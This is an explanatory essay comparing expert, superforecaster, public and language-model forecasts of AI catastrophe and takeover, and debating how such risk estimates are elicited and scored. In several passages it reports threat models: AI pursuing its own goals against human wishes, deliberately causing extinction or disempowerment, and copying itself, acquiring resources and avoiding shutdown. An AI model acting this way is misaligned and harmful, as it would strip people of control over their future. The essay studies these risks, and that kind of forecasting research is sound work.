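The organisers first have to write a question that will eventually have a clear answer. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days later the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's newest models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count, because the company had already released them. Someone who knew only the headline question might have thought that the forecast had come true. A takeover would be even harder to define, because the loss of control has to last. Deaths are easier to count, which is probably why most panels ask about them.

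Many panels then let their members discuss the question. In the *Delphi method*, people answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group by reputation. Answering again also clears up misunderstandings, since someone who took "catastrophe" to mean extinction can correct their answer after reading other people's reasons. But people may move towards the group's answer because disagreeing is uncomfortable, so agreement after several rounds doesn't prove the group is right.

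Finally, the organisers have to turn many answers into one. Most report the *median*, the middle answer when they are ranked. Suppose five forecasters put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median is 1%, the ordinary average (the mean) is about 11%, and the geometric mean is about 0.8%. The median's main advantage is that one careless answer can't move it far, but it would also stay at 1% if the most worried forecaster went from 50% to 99%. If you think any of the five might be right and can't tell which, the mean is the better estimate, for the same reason as with rival reference classes. A panel's median shows what a typical member thinks, which may not be the best estimate to draw from the whole group.

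### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated the dangers facing humanity. According to one of the institute's summaries, by Williams, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Another, by Hadshar, mistakenly swaps the two numbers.

Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote out their reasons, then joined teams, read one another's reasons and revised their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasters, so it offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

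| Median forecast in 2022 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| A catastrophe from any cause kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 9% | 20% |

In the first two rows, the experts are the AI specialists. Their estimates of the risk of extinction were about eight times as high as the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times as high for 2030, though both groups thought extinction by 2030 was very unlikely. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and more than four-fifths of that probability was for catastrophes that some people would survive. Hadshar reports that they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction when they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative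 would arrive by 2070.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much, despite the bonuses. The discussion may have been less substantial than its length suggests. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about a pandemic, waiting more than a week for feedback, and having forgotten nearly everything by the time it came. The participant had about a dozen team-mates, most of them with anonymous usernames.

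For the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from all causes, the top of the 95% confidence interval was only about twice the bottom. This means that another group of similar superforecasters would probably have had a similar median. The actual chance of extinction could still differ from 1% by more than a factor of two, because a large group of people who share a mistake will also have a stable median.

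Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The medians are still a useful record of what well-informed people believed at the time, but quoting them as current opinion would be misleading.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The institute also put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Their median estimate was 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1 in 30 million.

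titotal, who quotes the experiment at length, blames *anchoring*, the tendency of people who are unsure to stay close to whatever number they have just seen. In a well-known demonstration, people who had watched a roulette wheel stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Odds of "one in something" may bring lotteries and lightning to mind. Percentages have an anchor of their own, because people mostly use them for things like elections and rain, and rarely have reason to say 0.00001%.

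The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show how much each contributed to the fall. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one reader suspected that the examples mattered more, and proposed a survey that would pair percentages with mostly very rare events and odds with fairly common ones. If that reader is right, people answering in percentages should give the lower estimates in that survey. Another reader expected the effect to persist even with few examples, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 sounds higher than a risk of 0.1%.

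The experiment is better evidence that most of the graduates had no stable belief to report than that they really believed the smaller answer, 1 in 15 million. At the highest of the usual rates for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, a species has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of dying out between 2022 and 2100. People live on every continent and can store food, so they are surely safer than a typical mammal, but the smaller answer would make them about 2,000 times safer, even with nuclear weapons and AI in the world.

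It is uncertain how far this applies to the tournament's participants. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought it would affect them less because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller could still shift an estimate by a factor of 600. Earlier forecasts may also have anchored the specialists, whose median was 3%. A reader of Hadshar's summary pointed out that the tournament's background material on AI listed seven such forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%.

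### Three estimates from 2026

The institute's main source of current opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in November 2025 with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It surveys them about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth survey, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks.

The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median forecast was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They also forecast the risk by 2050 under two scenarios for AI progress. The median was 1% in the slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and 5% in the rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

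If those were the only two possibilities, a person who held all three views about 2050 would be giving the rapid scenario a one in four chance, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. This is a rough estimate, because the three medians may have come from different people. For anyone who thinks rapid progress is much more likely than that, as Paul Christiano does, the experts' figures for the rapid scenario, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, are more relevant than the 2%. In that scenario they also put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total danger to AI.

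The panel gave much higher probabilities to a lesser event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. In 2022 the superforecasters were much less worried than the experts about extinction, but general optimism can't explain this, because they rated the lesser event as more likely than the experts did. They seem to expect serious accidents but doubt that one will escalate to human extinction. The public's answers are harder to interpret. The graduates in 2022 gave extinction a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but the public in 2026 gave the lesser event only half the superforecasters' probability. People without much forecasting practice may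 be giving middling percentages to both kinds of event.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began collecting estimates from AI systems. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a regularly updated set of forecasts by four leading language models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5). On 10 September, their median probability that AI would be the immediate cause of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

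The four models' median estimate for 2050 was 6%. The lowest was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median of four estimates is the average of the middle two, so the three highest estimates must all be between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5's.

The third estimate comes from a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They first answered in September 2025, then revised their answers in October and November after seeing histograms of the panel's ratings and reading one another's comments.

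The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments take no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and designing weapons. They gave about 17% to AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, the category closest to takeover. Assuming practical and affordable precautions, they lowered these two estimates to 12% and 9%.

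Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but these categories overlap, so the same event could count under several of them. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

### What each figure counts

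| Panel | When it answered | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% superforecasters, 3% AI experts (medians) |
| Expert panel, wave 9 | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% (expert medians) |
| The same, with slow progress | May–June 2026 | as above | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
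| The same, with rapid progress | May–June 2026 | as above | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Expert panel, wave 9 | May–June 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% experts, 70% superforecasters, 35% public (medians) |
| Four language models (AIRO) | September 2026 | AI is the immediate cause of the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% (medians) |
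| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | AI that pursues its own goals causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage, or comparable harm to rights or democracy | late 2030 | about 17%, or 9% with precautions (means) |

The Delphi study's 17% is more than fifty times the expert panel's 0.3%, with almost the same deadline, mostly because the two figures are for events of very different sizes. The panel's figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold was one million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The panel's lesser event has the same $100 billion threshold, so it is a better comparison. The panel's experts gave that event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one in four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, close to the Delphi study's 17%. Some disagreement probably remains,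 because the Delphi figure covers only one of 24 kinds of risk and its threshold for deaths is much higher than the one for the panel's lesser event.

The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise. Saeri and colleagues compared their results with those of forecasting tournaments but called the comparison difficult because their own definition of a catastrophe was more lenient.

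Most of the forecasts in the table don't cover a takeover without mass death. The imaginary forecaster who gave takeover a 12% chance gave half of that to futures in which few people die. A question about the deaths of a tenth of humanity would miss that half, and a question about extinction would miss even more. Participants in the tournament who doubted that AI would kill everyone pointed out that the logistics would be extremely challenging, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people who live in remote places. Both are good reasons to expect survivors, but they don't affect whether the survivors would be in charge.

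The Delphi study is a partial exception. Its scale lists "authoritarian lock-in" and the complete abolition of rights as catastrophic, so an expert who thought of a bloodless takeover might have counted it. AIRO's forecasts include a separate question on AI-enabled human disempowerment, which is much closer to takeover than what the headline 6% measures.

The questions also include deaths unrelated to a takeover. If terrorists used an AI system to design a plague and released it themselves, one forecaster might call AI the direct cause and another might blame the terrorists. The table can't show how each panellist read the questions.

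Even so, definitions can't explain every difference. In September 2026 the four models estimated a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within a year, while Christiano gave a 4% chance of an irreversible loss of control over roughly the same period. Both numbers can be right only if at most 1 in 400 such losses of control would kill a tenth of humanity within the year. An AI that had just taken power might need people for a while, but putting the chance at 1 in 400 or less takes a lot of confidence, so the models' and Christiano's estimates of the chance of takeover itself probably differ.

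The expert panel and the language models are the most comparable pair in the table, because they answered nearly the same question about three months apart. The models' estimate for 2050 was three times the experts'.

### Who agrees to take part

Surveys of AI experts don't select people at random, and those invited can decline. Of the 826 people Saeri and colleagues could track after inviting them directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about the risks of AI may be more worried than their peers. The survey's design could strengthen this effect, because experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people often study a danger because it worries them.

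Suppose that 20% of the experts invited to a survey took part, and 60% of them thought a certain risk was above 10%. If only 20% of those who ignored the invitation would have agreed, the share among everyone invited would be 28%. The survey would then show majority support for a view that only a minority of the invited experts held, and nobody could tell this from the responses alone.

In the tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading danger. The experts were also more likely to drop out before the end (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is a more unusual choice for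 a working scientist than for a superforecaster. The scientists who persisted may have been unusually open to odd ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. Researchers could check this with a personality test or a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields.

But a selected group can still be right. People who study asteroids think about impacts more than most of us do, and we don't discount their estimates for that reason. If the arguments for AI risk are good, we would expect people who examine them closely to become worried and to accept invitations to talk about it. We can infer from selection that a panel's median isn't the whole profession's, but not which of the two is closer to the truth.

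The superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and someone can be very good at those without knowing much about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the tournament's near-term questions.

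The Delphi panel underrepresented some relevant groups. Only nine of the panellists who named an employer, about 4%, worked for a leading AI company, and four-fifths of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Employees of AI companies know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but they also have money and careers at stake.

### Do language models add information?

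Forecasts from AI systems avoid some of these problems, because human participants can refuse to take part, drop out or tire after hundreds of questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. But a benchmark can only score questions that have already resolved, so it gives little idea of how well a model forecasts events in 2050.

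The source of the models' numbers is also unclear. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources. A model that searches for the risk of an AI catastrophe is likely to find the surveys in the table, and its training text probably included earlier ones. If a model reads that experts estimate 2% and then reports something close to 2%, its answer gives little independent support for theirs.

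titotal describes how this happens among people. An influential thinker suggests 5% for some new danger, others adopt it because they have nothing better, and before long 5% is the moderate view that everybody seems to have reached independently. Numbers also lose their details as they spread. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters estimated "roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI", which was the AI specialists' median. The superforecasters' 0.38% has disappeared. A model that reads only that sentence would start from a figure eight times as high as the one that half the tournament would have given it.

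The models' median for 2050 was 6% and the expert panel's was 2%, so the models didn't just copy the panel. But 6% lies between the panel's figure and the much higher ones that prominent researchers give, so the models may have blended published opinions. The four models also aren't independent of one another, since two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all of them probably learned from much the same text. Three models that roughly agree are therefore weaker evidence than three people who worked on the question separately.

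The institute could test for copying by running the models twice, once with access to the web and once with every published forecast blocked. If the two runs gave very different answers, most of the original number would have come from other people's estimates. This test would not rule out copying from the training data, which may also contain published forecasts whose influence is hard to remove. The institute could also check the weekly updates. If an estimate rose after a serious incident but before anyone had published a new forecast, that would show that the models respond to events, though not that their starting estimate was right.

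Models may be most useful for studying how the questions affect the answers. A person asked about extinction in percentages and then in odds may remember the first answer. A model can start afresh each time, so researchers can vary the examples, the format and the definition one at a time, over thousands of runs. They could also ask separately about takeovers that kill a tenth of humanity and those that kill hardly anyone, which few human panels have had the patience to do.

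## Why do careful forecasters disagree, and can their records settle it?

In the 2022 tournament, few participants changed their minds about AI during four months of debate. Some readers blamed the format, including the blogger Scott Alexander. In July 2023 he wrote that he suspected many participants had never seriously encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a few months of discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb it. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried again that April and May, with fewer people, more time per person and AI as the only topic.

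Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and a journal version followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They used *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and other people who knew AI well, and the researchers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of these participants.

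Each participant had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's views. Participants also argued on a private forum, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
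|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left most people alive and working would not have counted.

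The sceptics' arguments explain little of the fall from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One had learned more about how often animals died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. The sixth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, which doesn't reflect more optimism about who ends up in control.

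Such stubbornness is fairly common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports what scholars said when asked whether an adversarial collaboration had shifted their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Those scholars had usually run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters had only each other's reasoning to consider.

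Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. Both groups wrote, for example, that killing every human is very hard and that alignment is a difficult technical problem. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of arguments for concern left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics may have understood the individual arguments better than the overall view connecting them.

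### What news would bring them closer?

The two groups also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. The researchers picked 33 of about 250 ideas for forecasts taking about ten minutes each, and four for forecasts taking about an hour.

The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

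Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with one participant from each side, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22%, so the expected gap between the two forecasters once the answer is known is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or a little under 22 points. On the researchers' measure, which uses logarithms, answering the question would remove about 5% of the disagreement. No other question due to be answered by 2030 did clearly better for the typical pair.

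That small gain comes entirely from the case in which the evaluators find nothing alarming and Yael becomes slightly less worried. If they did find the abilities, Blake and Yael would be further apart than before. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake, and the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. The concerned participants disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some would worry more because dangerous AI had come sooner than expected, while others would be reassured that the evaluators were good enough to catch it in time.

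The deadline is 31 December 2030, so as of late 2026 the question can't resolve "no" for another four years. A "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that the models have all three abilities, in real conditions or in tests very like them. The incidents of 2026, such as the Hugging Face hack, make the sceptics' 1% look low, but even a very serious incident doesn't settle the question by itself. The criteria are also open to dispute, because each evaluator decides what counts as "effective". A reader of the LessWrong copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that one interpretation of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others, because moving a leading model off its specialised hardware would take a team of human engineers.

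A "yes" would still be considerable evidence about how well the two groups forecast. The concerned group's median probability of a "yes" was 25 times the sceptics', while the sceptics' median probability of a "no" was only 1.3 times the concerned group's.

To be consistent, a sceptic with a very low estimate must also think it unlikely that the answer to any such question will raise it much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that raises their estimate to 1%, because 10% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

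For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would lower their estimate from 25% to about 6% if three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, halved theirs. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. The sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters would become worried. This kind of deference can be reasonable, since a person whose judgement you trust has probably changed their mind for a good reason. But evidence that persuades the people one camp trusts may not change the other camp's estimates.

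All these answers assume people know how they would react to events they haven't seen, and there are signs that they don't. The concerned group spent ten minutes on whether AI would cause two disasters of growing size by 2030, and their answers implied that such disasters would raise their median estimate of the risk to 37%. When they spent an hour on almost the same question, the answers implied a drop to 17% instead, presumably because some had begun to think about how governments would respond. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Several concerned participants had also expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, but political attention was the most common reason they gave for lowering them that spring.

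### Closer over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more closely when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
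| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers don't have to sum to the median of the total. On either figure, the sceptics thought serious trouble from AI was about as likely as the concerned group did, but mostly expected it later. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would beat people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

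That last question is closer to takeover than the questions about extinction are, although some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad. The sceptics expected a long delay because they thought robots would lag behind software, a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, and firms or governments might hold powerful AI back. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

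The agreement doesn't much help a government deciding what to do this decade, which needs to know whether the danger falls before 2050 or after 2200. The groups differ most on that timing. Forecasts for the year 3000 also have the least evidence behind them. The typical question in the competitions where superforecasters made their name stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock and colleagues have found that experts can beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, though they are much less accurate over that span than over two years.

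### Two starting points

The remaining disagreement is partly about what goals AI systems will have. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI deliberately causes human extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the concerned group's estimate was only about 17 times the sceptics'. Different views on how hard it would be to kill the last survivors explain some of the gap, but not most. When the researchers asked about the death of 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group said 32% and the sceptics 1%.

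The sceptics thought that an AI could have countless goals, few of which would require getting rid of people, and that violence takes resources and is risky for whoever starts it. The concerned participants answered that nearly any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and no one able to interfere.

This disagreement stems from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and predictions of upheaval usually fail, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. A participant with the alias Teshi called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people, like Soares, do the same with what must go right for humanity to survive. Both sides agreed that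 extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will wipe us out or that we will live safely beside something smarter than us.

The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that their position requires such arguments. Nothing like AI takeover has happened, so a sceptic can point to the record, while anyone who expects a break with it has to explain why. Another reader accepted this explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned group, since long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. On this view, an argument that doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough.

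This is a reasonable challenge. Safety researchers also have a motive to believe they are right, because that would make them some of the most important people in history, while superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake. But the challenge depends on how good the superforecasters' records are on AI.

### What the resolved questions show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with what happened and shows that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress.

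| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In 2022 the superforecasters expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the experts expected one in 2030. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this treats the results as independent, and the same rapid improvement in language models led to all four. The fair ratio is probably much closer to that for a single result.

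Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The participants therefore misjudged which technologies would advance quickly, rather than simply being slow to believe in new technology.

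The two groups scored about the same across all 38 questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the bottom of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Medians of many forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

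The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Their success is little reassurance about AI takeover, because a rule that always predicts no change would be right every year until a takeover happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute examined whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. It found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, several of them on subjects like hydrogen, so luck must account for some of the ranking and could hide a modest link. Currently, neither the more worried forecasters nor the less worried ones can claim that the most accurate forecasters agree with them.

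The AI results should still matter to the sceptics in the later collaboration, because many of them based their arguments on timing. One, with the alias James, said that the risk would look substantially different if the question were about the twenty-second century or later. If AI is progressing well ahead of the timetable the sceptics had in mind, they should move some of the 12% they assigned to the century after 2100 to the years before 2100. They could do this without changing their view of what goals AI systems will have.

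However, one of the collaboration's own questions suggests that AI progress alone may do little to change either group's estimate of the risk or settle their dispute. The question was whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk would be 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's would be 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

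More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Could a record expose exaggerated risks?

Even a long record might not reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. A forecaster's record comes from *scoring rules*, which grade each probability once the outcome is known. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 80% for rain gets ln 0.8, or −0.22, if it rains and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so the same forecast gets 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. For both rules, a score closer to zero is better.

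In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no scoring rule adequately penalizes forecasters who overestimate rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. The first might have the better overall record because of slightly more accurate forecasts about elections and oil prices, even while overestimating every remote danger by a factor of 10,000.

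Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. The events being forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of being ahead of G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating remote risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

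Those numbers depend on F and G forecasting *different* events, in which case most of the difference between their scores comes from who happened to get the easier questions. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do, their scores are identical on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, and all that luck cancels out.

On average F gains about 0.000025 points per question. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the number of questions has to be roughly

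2.7 × (variance of the difference in score) ÷ (average gain)².

| | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference, per question | about 0.5 | about 0.000025 |
| Questions needed | about 2 billion | about 108,000 |
| Of these, with a true probability below 1% | about 20 million | about 1,080 |

The two billion is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure because they left out constant factors to get a rough order of magnitude. Sharing the questions cuts the number by a factor of 20,000. An organiser who picked only events with a true chance below 1% would need about 1,000, but the estimate is rough because only about five of those events would happen.

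Gross exaggeration is even easier to expose. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events whose real chance is one in a million, and none of them occurs, then by the rule of three that outcome had only a 5% chance under those forecasts.

So the scoring rules could in principle reveal the habit, but only with hundreds of resolved questions about remote events. Forecasters don't have that many. The largest tournament on existential risk had produced 38 resolved questions of every kind after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that skill at one kind of question needn't carry over to another, is harder to answer. If a forecaster with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it. Similarly, a thousand questions about earthquakes and coups would show who exaggerates those risks, but might not show who exaggerates the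 risk of AI takeover.

They also think that scoring rules push people towards high answers. Someone who says 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to stay at the upper end of the plausible range. But this is mostly the right thing to do. Suppose you think the real risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The answer with the best expected score is the average, 3.7%, which is well above the middle value of 1%. It is also the right probability to act on, for the same reason as with rival reference classes. The rule doesn't inflate the forecast here, although a reader would be wrong to take 3.7% for the forecaster's typical guess.

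### Five per cent out of modesty

A more ordinary source of exaggeration is the wish to be modest, which titotal calls humility bias. Ed, the friend who guessed 5% for a giant eruption at Yellowstone, was in effect following a rule that any event he knew little about must have at least a one in twenty chance. The rule felt modest to him, but it is a strong claim about the world, because anyone who applied it to 50 unrelated dangers would have to be at least 92% sure that one or more of them would happen.

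People can often be confident about an answer without knowing the details. Nobody can calculate the chance that Vladimir Putin will die next year by slipping on a banana peel, but everyone knows that it is tiny. titotal argues that a forum post about asteroid deflection overlooked this. Its author thought it overconfident to put the chance of somebody using the technology to steer an asteroid into the Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. But hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, the plot would need dozens or hundreds of helpers, and a planet is a small target in mostly empty space.

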